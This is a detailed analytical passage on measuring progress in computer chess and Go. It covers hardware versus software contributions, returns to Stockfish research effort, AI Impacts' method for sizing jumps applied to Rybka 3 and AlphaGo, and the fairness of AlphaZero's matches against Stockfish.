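Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, reached nearly the opposite result in 2010. He ran version 10.18, from 1995, and version 23.4, from 2010, on the same hardware, and the newer version was 360 points stronger. *old crafty vs new crafty on new hardware* describes a check in which both versions searched about four million positions per second on a single processor, so the older version wasn't weaker because of slow code.

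Hyatt then slowed the old version down. He reports in *Final results* that halving its speed lowered its rating by 76 points, and halving it again lowered it by another 88. He used 80 points per doubling and assumed that computers had become 1,024 times faster since 1995, which is ten doublings. Faster computers therefore contributed 800 points, and software contributed the remaining 31% of the total gain.

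VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, notes that Hyatt trusted the ratio between the hardware and software gains more than either estimate. The 800-point estimate for hardware extrapolates from two halvings of speed to ten, and Hyatt suspected that the losses would grow at lower speeds, which would increase hardware's share. But the test covers only Crafty and could miss improvements in other programs. If the best engine of each year had gained 300 points more than Crafty over the period, software's share would rise to 45%.

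*Computer chess progress over the last 20 years!*, by the forum member fierz, follows the best engines instead. He used CCRL ratings from 2006 onwards and SSDF ratings before that, corrected for slower test machines. Whenever the machine or the list changed, he calculated the correction from one or two engines that had ratings on both the old and the new one. On this scale, the best engine's rating rose from 2,524 in 1997 to 3,267 in 2015, a gain of 743 points from software alone. The largest yearly gain, 107 points in 2006, coincides with his switch from SSDF to CCRL, so it may be partly an artefact of the switch.

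Another member, Joost Buijs, objected that one or two engines can't connect separate rating pools, and thought the real gain was 450 points at most. He also suspected that fierz had forgotten to correct the earliest ratings, because fierz's supposedly corrected rating for Rebel 8, 2,524, was almost the same as the 2,519 on SSDF's list of September 1997. But SSDF lowered its ratings by 100 points in 2000, and fierz probably added his correction of 112 points to the lowered rating. Without that correction, his figure for Rebel would be 2,412, which is 107 below the 1997 value. This explains only part of the discrepancy Buijs found for another engine, Hiarcs 6.

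Buijs had a better argument that the correction for hardware was too small. The fastest machine in the SSDF data was more than six times as fast as the slowest, yet fierz valued the difference at only 119 points. At 70 points per doubling, the difference would be worth about 180, which would reduce the software gain to roughly 680, still far more than 450.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) looked beyond chess to areas such as factoring and scheduling-type optimization. She found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, so software accounted for between a third and a half of the total. Most improvements were small, and progress was fairly smooth. AI Impacts cautions that these findings don't cover anything since 2013.

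| Estimate | Period | Software gain | Hardware gain | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyatt, Crafty | 1995–2010 | 360 | 800 | 31% |
| Grace, six fields | up to 2013 | – | – | 33–50% |
| fierz, best engines | 1997–2015 | 743 | 500 (his rough estimate) | 60% |
| Hippke, Stockfish | 2013–2021 | 379 | 189 | 67% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how fast hardware improved. Hyatt assumed ten doublings of computer speed in 15 years, while Hippke found three in eight years. Even if programmers had worked equally well in both periods, software's share would have risen because computers were improving more slowly. The choice of program also matters. Crafty gained 24 points a year from software, the best engines gained 41, and Stockfish gained 47.

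The yearly gain on equal hardware is more useful for judging jumps than software's share. If a new method adds 270 points on the same computer, the right comparison is about 41 points a year, the rate for the best engines, rather than SSDF's 54. The gain then equals six and a half years of earlier progress instead of five.

### Computing power over six decades

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) seems to give hardware far more credit. Thompson and colleagues collected ratings and search speeds for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a straight line to 31 of them. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling, and computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. In Go, a tenfold increase was associated with a similar gain of 246 points, but computing power accounted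 for only 49% of the variation, and programs' ratings typically differed from the fitted line by about 400 points.

Programs and computers improved together, so a line fitted to computing power also picks up the effect of better algorithms, and the 88% can't be read as the share of progress that hardware caused. If software had improved exactly in step with hardware, computing power would account for all of the variation even if half the progress had come from software. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure includes the algorithms needed to use the extra power. They cite engineers' experiments as proof that more computing improves results, but those experiments don't show how much of the historical gain came from computing.

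If the slope includes software gains, it should be steeper than the effect of speed alone, but 73 points is slightly less than Hyatt's 80, which favours their reading. The rating scale may explain the difference, though. Ratings up to 2006 relied on games against people, and the gap between two engines can be smaller when each plays humans than when they play each other.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that steady progress requires exponential growth in computing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that, for games, this is partly because the rating scale is logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in computing adds 242 points, which makes the odds of winning about four times better, so progress looks less stagnant when measured in odds than in points.

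### How much progress research effort buys

Software gains also depend on how much work people put in. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied this for Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. They measured its efficiency, A, by how much less computing it needed for the same level of play. For research effort, I, they used the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's distributed network for trying out changes. Their model is

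yearly growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

where θ is a constant, λ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. If effort keeps growing at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast.

Fitting the model to 255 measurements gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. Effort grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%, and dividing the second rate by the first gives r = 2.4, but this shortcut works only once growth has settled into a steady pattern. According to the model, Stockfish was improving faster than the growth in testing could sustain. If effort grew by 10% a year, efficiency would grow by about 8% a year in the long run.

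This result depends on how Erdil and colleagues converted rating points into efficiency. They assumed that doubling an engine's speed adds 99 points, however strong the engine is. If doubling adds fewer points to stronger engines, a recent gain of 99 points represents more than a doubling of efficiency, and the model understates how productive recent research was. Ratings from games between versions of Stockfish have the opposite effect, because they exaggerate gains. In the team's own tests, version 13 rated 631 points above version 3. The conversion turns that gap into an 82-fold improvement, but Hippke's direct test found a 32-fold improvement.

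Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because volunteers may run more tests when the project looks promising. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this. They did find statistical evidence that testing effort influences progress (p = 0.004), but they consider it weaker than they would like.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this the most detailed study of returns to software research. The estimate matters because if r is above 1, software that did its own research could improve at an ever-increasing rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists the chess estimate as 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. That is near the bottom of published central estimates, which run from about 0.8 to 4. Two estimates for computer vision are 1.2 and 1.26. The chess range includes 1, so even in the field with the best data, it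 is unclear whether r is above or below the threshold.

Estimates for AI research have a further weakness, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains credited to software may have depended on it. Stockfish also has this problem to some degree, since the number of Fishtest tests depends on the number and speed of the computers people lend to the project.

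## Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress: Rybka and AlphaGo

Converting a rise in rating into years of earlier progress takes simple arithmetic, and most disagreement about chess and Go is over the inputs. AI Impacts wrote down a standard procedure and applied it to chess. It has not published a case study of Go, although *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a list of research ideas in which the group called Go ratings, adjusted for hardware, a particularly important case to check. The main estimate for Go comes from a 2021 conversation between two people who disagreed about how abrupt AI progress is likely to be.

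### From rating points to years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as it stood in December 2019. For each record, the researchers take these steps:

1. Choose a measure of performance and collect the best known value at each date.
2. For each new value, decide which stretch of the earlier record counts as the trend, and calculate its average yearly gain from the first and last values in that stretch.
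3. Divide the gain since the previous value by that yearly rate.
4. Subtract the years that passed between the two values.

As a formula:

jump in years = (gain since the previous value / earlier yearly gain) − years elapsed

Suppose a record stands at 600 units, has been rising by 2 units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. That is well above AI Impacts' threshold of 10 years, but just below the 100 it requires for a large jump.

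Because of the last step, a record that stands still for a long time and then catches up all at once doesn't count as a jump. This matters for Go, where programs improved slowly in the years before AlphaGo.

The second step depends most on the researcher's judgement. AI Impacts usually assumes a straight line or an exponential curve. It starts a new trend if progress has clearly become faster, but only after two unusual gains in a row. The choice of curve can decide the result. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of ten years or more when measured against a straight line or an exponential, but none when measured against a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential. This is one reason why AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" only if it judges that the earlier trend was clear enough.

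AI Impacts found at least one ten-year jump in 20 of the 38 trends it examined. But it picked those trends because somebody suspected a jump, so such jumps are probably less common in technology generally.

### The 2008 step in chess

No year in the chess record reached the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses, but that threshold is hard to reach in chess. At the long-run average of 54 points a year, a ten-year jump within a single year would need ten years' gain on top of the 54 points expected that year. That is a rise of 594 points, which would require the new leader to score 97% against the old one.

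The four-year jump of 2008 means that one year brought five years of progress, or 250 to 300 points at the earlier rates of 50 to 60 points a year.

When Rybka 3 replaced Rybka 2.3.1 at the top of the Swedish SSDF list, the testers also moved from a 1,200 MHz processor to a four-core processor running at 2.4 GHz. The SSDF ratings alone can't show how much of the rise in the top rating came from the engine and how much from the hardware. Grace therefore turned to the CCRL and CEGT rating lists, which hadn't changed their hardware at that time. Their top ratings also rose sharply when Rybka 3 appeared, so the new engine must account for part of the SSDF rise.

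The Swedish list's compilers reported that the average program gained 120 points when the new machine was introduced. Grace found that ratings rose about 120 points more on the Swedish list than on the other two lists. If the machine contributed 120 points, Rybka 3 contributed 130 to 180.

The machine may have contributed more than that. Grace estimated that each doubling of the number of cores adds 30 to 60 points, and that moving to a 64-bit operating system adds about 30. Two doublings of cores and the new operating system would then explain almost all of the 120 points, leaving between nothing and 30 for a doubling of processor speed. Chess programmers usually put a doubling of speed at 60 points and a doubling of cores at 40, which, with the 30 for the operating system, would make the whole upgrade worth 170. An average over all programs may also understate the gain for those that could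 use all four cores, as Rybka 3 could. If the upgrade added 170 points, Rybka 3 contributed only 80 to 130.

The best engines usually gained 41 points a year on equal hardware. At that rate, Rybka 3's 80 to 180 points equal two to four and a half years of software progress, which is a jump of roughly one to three and a half years beyond the trend.

Engines improved little in the years after Rybka 3. Grace compared engines on CCRL's list that ran on the same number of processors, and found that the best engine of 2013, a version of Komodo, was 256 points stronger than the leader of 2006, Rybka 1.1. That is 37 points a year, close to the usual rate, but almost all of the gain came in the 2008 step. Several years of progress seem to have come early with Rybka 3, and a researcher who had ratings only for 2006 and 2013 would see no jump.

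Lists with constant hardware have their own faults. CEGT's top engines all dropped by about 200 points at the start of 2012, although no engine had become weaker, and a CCRL tester told Grace that some late jumps on CCRL's list probably came from experiments with the rating method. But a change of method on one list can't explain the 2008 jump, because that jump appears on all three lists.

### Computer Go before AlphaGo

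Go has no record comparable to the Swedish chess list, so Grace had to combine several kinds of evidence to estimate that Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades. The data end in 2013.

The best evidence for the 1990s comes from the Ing Cup, a tournament for programs that ran until 2000. The winning program then played teenagers rated about 6 dan, with a handicap in its favour, and the organisers offered larger prizes for winning with fewer stones. The smallest handicap with which a program won fell by a little under one stone a year on average, but it fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't change in three others.

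Other early figures are informed guesses. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, warned Grace that data from this period are poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. The data improve once programs start playing people on the KGS server. From 2009 to 2013, the rating of one version of the program Zen rose by close to one dan a year.

These ratings reflect both better software and faster computers. Programs on KGS could run on any machine, and their owners tended to use more powerful ones for important tournaments. Experiments with three Go programs suggested that doubling computing power added around 100 rating points in the middle of the range, and less at the top. On that basis, Grace thought hardware might account for about half of the progress.

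Monte Carlo tree search made programs much stronger, by Plaat's account, and by 2009 those using it held low dan ranks on KGS. *Computer Go* reports that Zen reached 5 dan in 2011, running on 26 cores and playing at 15 seconds per move. Progress then seems to have slowed. The next table combines results from that article with two games from computer-go.info's *Past computer-computer results*:

| Year | Program | Opponent | Handicap stones for the program | Result |
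|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | MogoTW | Catalin Taranu, 5 dan professional | 7 | Program won |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan professional | 5, then 4 | Program won both |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan professional | 4 | Program won |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Franz-Jozef Dickhut, 6 dan amateur | 0 | Program won the first game but lost the match |
| July 2016 | Zen | Cho Hye-yeon, 9 dan professional | 2 | Program won |
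| July 2016 | Darkforest | Chou Chun-hsun, 9 dan professional | 2 | Program lost |

The handicap with which a program could beat a top-grade professional fell from four stones in 2012 to two in 2016, or half a stone a year. Most of these results come from single games, so the rate is very uncertain, but it fits the slower rise in KGS ranks.

The last two games took place after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol without a handicap. They suggest that AlphaGo's nearest rivals were still around two stones weaker than the best professionals.

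Those rivals had also begun to use neural networks. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) described darkforest, a Facebook program whose network chooses moves by predicting how the game will continue. Without tree search, the network held 3 dan on KGS. Earlier networks of this kind had been estimated at 4 to 5 kyu, six or seven grades lower, based on games against other programs. With tree search added, darkforest came third in the KGS tournament of January 2016. *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017) gives darkforest's stable rank as 5 dan.

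Miles Brundage reviewed this history for the Future of Life Institute the day before the Lee Sedol match. He notes that an experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7 dan range in January 2016, reportedly because its author had added neural networks. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui by then, but DeepMind didn't publish its paper until the end of that month. Other programmers had therefore started using neural networks without a description of AlphaGo to follow.

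The two grades between 5 and 7 dan span about 460 points on the AlphaGo scale. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui, was rated 1,215 points above Crazy Stone. If Crazy Stone was near 5 dan, as Zen had been, the experimental Zen would have closed more than a third of that gap.

### AlphaGo's training and matches

Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo's policy network to copy human moves, then trained it to win through self-play. Next, they trained the value network to predict the winners of games the improved policy network played against itself. A smaller, faster network, also trained on human moves, played out games during the search.

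Brundage estimates that 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo. One or two worked on darkforest, and individuals, pairs or university groups wrote most earlier Go programs. Some of the jump may therefore reflect how little effort Go had received before. There is no agreed way to adjust a rating for team size, so the calculations below make no such adjustment.

Fan Hui lost all five formal games to AlphaGo in October 2015 but won two of five informal games with less thinking time. AlphaGo scored 80% over the ten games, which is also what the published ratings predict (3,144 for AlphaGo and 2,908 for Fan Hui). This agreement doesn't test the ratings, because Fan Hui's games are the only link between the programs and the human anchor. With so few games, all the programs could be rated well over 100 points too high or too low relative to people. Such an error wouldn't change the size of the jump,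 which depends only on the gaps between programs.

AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol 4–1 five months later, was rated 595 points, or two and a half stones, above AlphaGo Fan.

A narrow match win doesn't prove that a program is stronger than its opponent, and AI Impacts dates superhuman play to 2017. In May of that year, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. In October, DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero had won 89 of 100 games against the version that played Ke Jie. AI Impacts points out that if the May version could beat Ke Jie in more than 11% of games, the October version should beat him more than half the time. The threshold is 11% because odds multiply in the rating model, so the October version's odds against Ke Jie would be 89/11 × 11/89 = 1, or even.

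### Christiano's estimate for Go

In a written conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in September 2021, Paul Christiano tried to work out the size of the jump. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thought that AlphaGo should have surprised people who expect smooth progress.

Christiano first measured AlphaGo's progress in stones. He put the best programs of 2012 at 4 to 5 amateur dan, and AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui about four years later, four to five stones higher. That gain was close to the trend of one stone a year, and he attributed one of the stones to greater computing power during play. But AlphaGo Fan's successor was about eight stones stronger, which put DeepMind's best system seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. Christiano thought computing power explained about three of these stones, and he estimated that the system was five or six years ahead.

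He then repeated the estimate in rating points and got a larger number:

| Step | Years |
|---|---|
| 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, at 200 points a year | 16 |
| After subtracting the 5 years from 2012 to 2017 | 11 |
| After subtracting at least 2 years for hardware | 9 |
| After allowing for inflated self-play ratings | 7 to 9 |
| His final best guess | about 10 |

Christiano gave no calculation for the final increase. He said 10 was his best guess, all things considered, and agreed that it was much larger than his first estimate of 5.

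He called the system AlphaZero, but his figure of 3,200 points comes from the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 is 3,256 points above Crazy Stone's 1,929, which is close to his figure.

Christiano didn't give enough support for the rate of 200 points a year. He accepted DeepMind's value of 230 points per stone and Grace's rate of about one stone a year, which together give 230 points a year. At that rate, 3,200 points equal 13.9 years of progress and the jump is 8.9 years, which is below AI Impacts' threshold even before any deductions.

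A rate below 230 points a year could still be right. DeepMind's conversion applies to amateur dan grades, and most of the progress since 1980 took place among weaker programs. If a stone was worth fewer rating points at those lower levels, the long-run trend in rating points was slower. At 150 points a year, for example, the jump would equal 16 years of earlier progress.

Christiano's starting date of 2012 is also open to question, because the 3,200-point gap seems to be measured from the version of Crazy Stone that DeepMind tested, a 2015 program. If the count starts in 2015, AlphaGo Zero arrived after two years instead of five, and his 11 years become 14. Starting in 2012 is reasonable if programs hardly improved between 2012 and 2015, as their KGS ranks suggest. AI Impacts' rule about records that stand still also supports the earlier date.

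Correcting for self-play ratings could change the result by several years. The 2,041 points between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero come from games among DeepMind's own programs. If that gap shrank to two thirds of its size, as the gaps between chess engines did in Kaufman's test against Leela Chess Zero, it would lose 680 points, or 3.4 years at Christiano's rate. That loss and his deduction for hardware would together reduce the jump from 11 years to between five and six. The chess figure may not apply to Go, but this correction could matter more than the one for hardware.

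### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano had chosen his measure in hindsight. He asked what the chess record would look like in handicap pawns, and worried that someone had tried different scales until AlphaGo looked predictable. He also asked whether professional grades are close together in rating points or only in handicap stones.

Christiano replied that he was using "stone" for a fixed number of rating points, not for a handicap, and that the graph of progress in Go predated AlphaGo. This answers part of the objection, because Grace published the one-stone trend in 2013, so nobody could have fitted it to AlphaGo's results. But the conversion to 230 points came from DeepMind's own paper, and Christiano admitted that he didn't fully believe it. He also chose the years 2012 and 2017 after the fact.

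Professional grades do seem to be closer together in rating points than amateur ones. Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional, was rated 2,908, and Brundage put Lee Sedol, a 9 dan, at around 3,500. The gap works out to about 85 points per professional grade, compared with 230 per amateur grade. This supports Christiano's claim that strong amateur play is only a few stones below the best professionals, though the 85-point figure relies on a rough estimate of Lee's rating.

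Yudkowsky also doubted that the programs of 2012 played at 5 dan, and suspected that they had earned the rank under narrow conditions, such as very fast games. He was right about the conditions, since Zen reached 5 dan at 15 seconds per move. But results from slower games suggest a similar level. If a professional grade is worth a third of a stone, a 9 dan professional is equivalent to about 10 amateur dan. Programs that beat such players with a four-stone handicap were therefore near 6 dan. Crazy Stone also beat a 6 dan amateur in a game in 2014.

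An error in this baseline would hardly change Christiano's second estimate. DeepMind measured the gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Zero in rating points, so dan ranks affect only the earlier trend. If the programs of 2012 were two grades weaker than they seemed, progress since 1980 would have been about 0.94 stones a year instead of one.

The objection about scale had more effect. Yudkowsky said rating points were the obvious measure, and Christiano's estimate doubled when he used them.

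### Brundage's correction for hardware

Brundage argued in 2016 that much of AlphaGo's lead came from its computers. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on machines of different sizes, and the version rated as "a single machine" used 48 CPUs and eight GPUs. Crazy Stone used slightly fewer CPUs and no GPUs. With one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and possibly no stronger than the newest version of Zen. The largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program.

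The size of the correction depends on which version stands for equal hardware:

| AlphaGo version | Rating | Lead over Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|
| 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | about 2,200 | about 270 |
| 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 961 |
| 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs (against Fan Hui) | 3,144 | 1,215 |

If the eight-GPU version is the fair comparison, extra hardware added 254 points to the match version's rating, or a little over one year of progress. If the one-GPU version is the fair comparison, extra hardware added more than 900 points, or over four years of progress, and the new method added about one stone.

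The ratings suggest that one GPU was too few for this design. Going from one GPU to eight added about 230 points per doubling, while going from eight to 176 added only 57, even though the number of CPUs also rose. Neural networks run much faster on GPUs, so a version with 48 CPUs and one GPU may have spent much of its time waiting for the networks. Brundage's comparison is still the closest to Crazy Stone's hardware, but it probably puts AlphaGo's method at a disadvantage.

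There may be no fair version of this test. Part of AlphaGo's advantage was that it could use eight GPUs, which Crazy Stone couldn't have done even if it had had them. Chess engines that programmers have adapted to faster computers raise the same problem. Brundage thought darkforest on equal hardware would make the best comparison, since it also used GPUs, but darkforest was offline at the time and ran on a different mix of processors.

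If a jump is corrected for hardware, the trend it is compared with also has to be corrected. One-GPU AlphaGo's lead of 270 points comes from software, so it should be compared with the earlier gain from software alone. If Grace is right that hardware produced about half of the progress in Go, software added about 115 points a year, and 270 points equal a little over two years of earlier progress instead of one.

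The same choice affects Christiano's figure. He kept the full trend of 200 points a year, which already includes ordinary hardware improvements, and deducted only the gain from extra hardware. This leaves 1,800 points above the trend, or nine years of total progress. Measured against a software trend of 100 points a year, the same 1,800 points are a lead of 18 years. Both figures are correct, but a researcher comparing either with a jump in another technology has to know whether it measures years of total progress or years of software progress.

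### How the size of the Go jump depends on the assumptions

The next table applies the AI Impacts formula to three versions of AlphaGo, before any deduction for hardware or self-play. Each gain is the version's rating minus Crazy Stone's rating of 1,929.

| System | Gain in points | Jump from 2012, at 200 / 230 points a year | Jump from 2015, at 200 / 230 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 1,215 | 3 / 2 years | 6 / 5 years |
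| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 1,810 | 5 / 4 years | 8 / 7 years |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 3,256 | 11 / 9 years | 14 / 12 years |

The result depends most on which version of AlphaGo is measured. At these rates, neither of the versions that played the famous matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol reaches ten years. Brundage's hardware correction would take one to five years off the figures for AlphaGo Fan, which could leave nothing. AlphaGo Zero passes ten years in three of its four columns. After Christiano's two-year deduction for hardware, it stays above ten only if the count starts in 2015, and only barely at 230 points a year. A large correction for self-play could bring those figures below ten too.

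Choosing a different earlier rate could overturn all of these results. Zen's best rank rose from 5 dan in 2011 to 7 dan in January 2016, or about 90 points a year. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero was about 30 years ahead. The jump would be much smaller if measured against the two or three years after 2009, when Monte Carlo programs were improving quickly. The long-run rate of one stone a year falls between the rates of the fast and slow periods. With so little data, AI Impacts might not call any of these jumps robust.

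The jump also looks smaller when researchers measure it year by year, as AI Impacts did for chess. If Crazy Stone's rating is used as the record at the end of 2014, the record rose by 1,215 points in 2015 (a jump of four to five years), 595 in 2016 (about two years) and 1,446 in 2017 (five to six years). No single jump reaches ten years, though together they put Go more than ten years ahead of its old trend.

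Three large gains in a row look more like a change in slope than a single jump. *I. The search for discontinuities*, an account of the AI Impacts project, describes the same pattern in the heights of the Egyptian pyramids, where the first jump began a period of faster growth. Under AI Impacts' rules, a researcher can adopt a new trend after two unusual gains. By the end of 2016 that trend would have been about 900 points a year, and AlphaGo Zero's gain in 2017 would have put it only about seven months ahead of the trend.

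## Testing a self-play system against earlier engines

AlphaGo Zero's rating, far above the old Go trend, is based on games among DeepMind's own programs. DeepMind could test its next program, AlphaZero, more directly in chess and shogi, because other programmers had already built strong engines for those games. A match against such an engine measures the gap without a chain of programs in between. But the result holds only for the conditions of the match, and almost any of them can favor one side.

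### What a fair match has to fix

| Condition | Choice that favours the new system | Choice that favours the earlier engine |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's version | An old release | A release from long after the new system's training ended |
| Hardware | Chips that only the new system can use | A machine without those chips |
| Memory | Too little for a fast engine to store its work | Endgame tables that only the earlier engine can read |
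| Time limit | A fixed time per move, if the earlier engine is built to budget its time | Very short games, if the new system gains more from extra time |
| Openings | No opening book, if the earlier engine normally uses one | A well-prepared book against an opponent without one |

As with AlphaGo and Crazy Stone, no hardware setting is neutral when two programs need different chips. AlphaZero runs its neural network on TPUs, chips Google designed for such work, while the versions of Stockfish it faced could run only on ordinary processors. An organiser could give both sides machines of equal price or equal power consumption, but the two rules might allow AlphaZero different numbers of chips. A time handicap partly avoids the problem, because a system that wins with a tenth of its opponent's time would also have won with equal time on a machine ten times slower.

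An engine's most important memory is its hash table, which stores positions it has already examined. When a different order of moves leads to the same position, the engine looks up the result instead of analysing the position again. Once a small table fills up, the engine has to overwrite entries it may still need.

Two engines that always start from the usual position may repeat whole games, which adds no information. Testers therefore often choose a set of openings and have the engines play each one twice, with colours reversed. They can then score the two games as a pair, so an opening that always wins for White gives neither engine an advantage. Stockfish's developers reported that version 15 was 36 rating points ahead of version 14 and won nine pairs for every pair it lost. A 36-point lead predicts a score of only 55%, so a lead that looks small in rating points can be very consistent.

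### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero follows AlphaGo Zero's method with the parts specific to Go removed. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, with almost the same settings. Training repeats these steps:

1. The network starts with random weights. It takes in the board as a stack of grids and produces a probability for every move (p) and a forecast of the result (v), which runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
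2. Before each move of a game against itself, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations, guided by p and v.
3. The share of visits that each move received forms a second set of probabilities (π). During training the program picks its move at random in proportion to these shares, and some added noise makes it try unusual moves.
4. When the game ends, the program records the result (z) as −1, 0 or +1.
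5. A training step changes the weights so that v moves closer to z, and p moves closer to π.
6. The next games use the new weights.

Silver and colleagues express step 5 as a quantity to be made as small as possible:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. For a game the player won, a forecast of 0.2 gives an error of 0.64, and a forecast of 0.5 gives 0.25. The second term shrinks as the network's probabilities approach those of the search. If a position has two legal moves and the search gave them 80% and 20% of its visits, this term is 0.69 when the network assigns the moves equal probabilities and 0.50, the lowest possible value, when its probabilities match the search's. The last term discourages very large weights, where θ stands for the network's weights and c is a constant.

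AlphaGo Zero replaced the network that generated its games only when a new one won 55% of games against it. AlphaZero drops that test and updates a single network continually. It also estimates the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in draws.

Earlier programs, such as the 2015 neural-network engine Giraffe, had also taught themselves chess. Giraffe trained by self-play and reached about the level of an international master, well below the best engines. It combined its network with the classic alpha-beta search. Silver and colleagues suggest that this combination had struggled because alpha-beta search passes the value of the best-looking line up to the current position, along with the network's largest errors. Monte Carlo tree search averages the network's evaluations over many positions, so some of the errors cancel out.

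AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours and 44 million games. It passed Stockfish after four hours, but 5,000 TPUs were generating games during that time. A single TPU would have taken more than two years to do the same work.

### The matches of December 2017

DeepMind tested AlphaZero in three 100-game matches, with one minute per move. The chess opponent was Stockfish 8, and the shogi opponent was Elmo, the 2017 champion of the Computer Shogi Association. Each ran on 64 processor threads with 1 GB of hash memory. In Go, AlphaZero played a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero each ran on one machine with four TPUs.

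The rating gaps below follow from the scores, and the ranges treat each game as an independent result.

| Game | Wins, draws, losses | Score | Rating gap | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 28, 72, 0 | 64% | 100 | 68 to 134 |
| Shogi | 90, 2, 8 | 91% | 402 | about 310 to 570 |
| Go | 60, 0, 40 | 60% | 70 | 3 to 144 |

One hundred games were enough to show that AlphaZero was stronger in chess and shogi under these conditions, but the Go result only just rules out equal strength.

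The rating gap in chess also depended heavily on who moved first. AlphaZero won 25 games and drew 25 with White, a lead of 191 rating points, but won three and drew 47 with Black, a lead of 21.

### Objections from chess programmers and players

*AlphaZero Chess* includes a comment that Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, sent to the chess journalist Peter Doggers. Romstad thought the match results were "not particularly meaningful" by themselves. Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them, and a fixed minute per move made that work useless. The Stockfish version was a year old and ran on far more threads than anyone had properly tested. Its 1 GB hash table was also much too small for that many threads. At 70 million positions per second, Stockfish examined 4.2 billion positions in a minute, so the table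 had only about a quarter of a byte for each.

Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans". He expected a much higher share of draws under normal conditions, and he had no doubt that DeepMind could have made AlphaZero stronger with more work.

Klein reports in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected to Stockfish's lack of an opening book and called the match "dishonest", although he expected AlphaZero to win a fair match too, by a smaller margin. Kaufman pointed out that AlphaZero had in effect built its own opening book during training, so in a fairer match Stockfish would have had a good book too.

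Nakamura's complaint about hardware was weaker. He told Doggers that AlphaZero was basically using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. But AlphaZero used thousands of TPUs only for training, and Stockfish ran on 64 threads, which few laptops can do. Still, the four TPUs AlphaZero played on were hard to compare with anything a chess player could buy.

### The longer match in the 2018 paper

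DeepMind answered most of these objections a year later. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) describes a new match against Stockfish 8, which ran on as many processor cores as engines had in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) adds the full score and the memory settings.

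| | December 2017 | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Hash memory | 1 GB | 32 GB, plus endgame tables |
| Time limit | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Rating gap | 100 | 52 |
| 95% range | 68 to 134 | 44 to 60 |

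AlphaZero also won the rerun, but its lead in rating points was only half as large as in the first match. Press reports obscured this. In *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* (2018), the chess journalist Albert Silver wrote that the result was roughly the same and put AlphaZero's performance at +104, twice what the score implies. He also wrote that the first match used 32 MB of hash memory, but the figure in the first paper is 1 GB.

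The difference between the two scores is nearly three times its standard error, so luck alone probably didn't cause it. Draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted. But DeepMind changed the time limit, the memory and the processors all at once, so nobody can tell from these matches how much each had held Stockfish back.

Silver and colleagues also tried other opponents and openings:

- **Newer version.** AlphaZero beat a development version of Stockfish from 13 January 2018, which Pete identifies as Stockfish 9, with almost the same results as against version 8.
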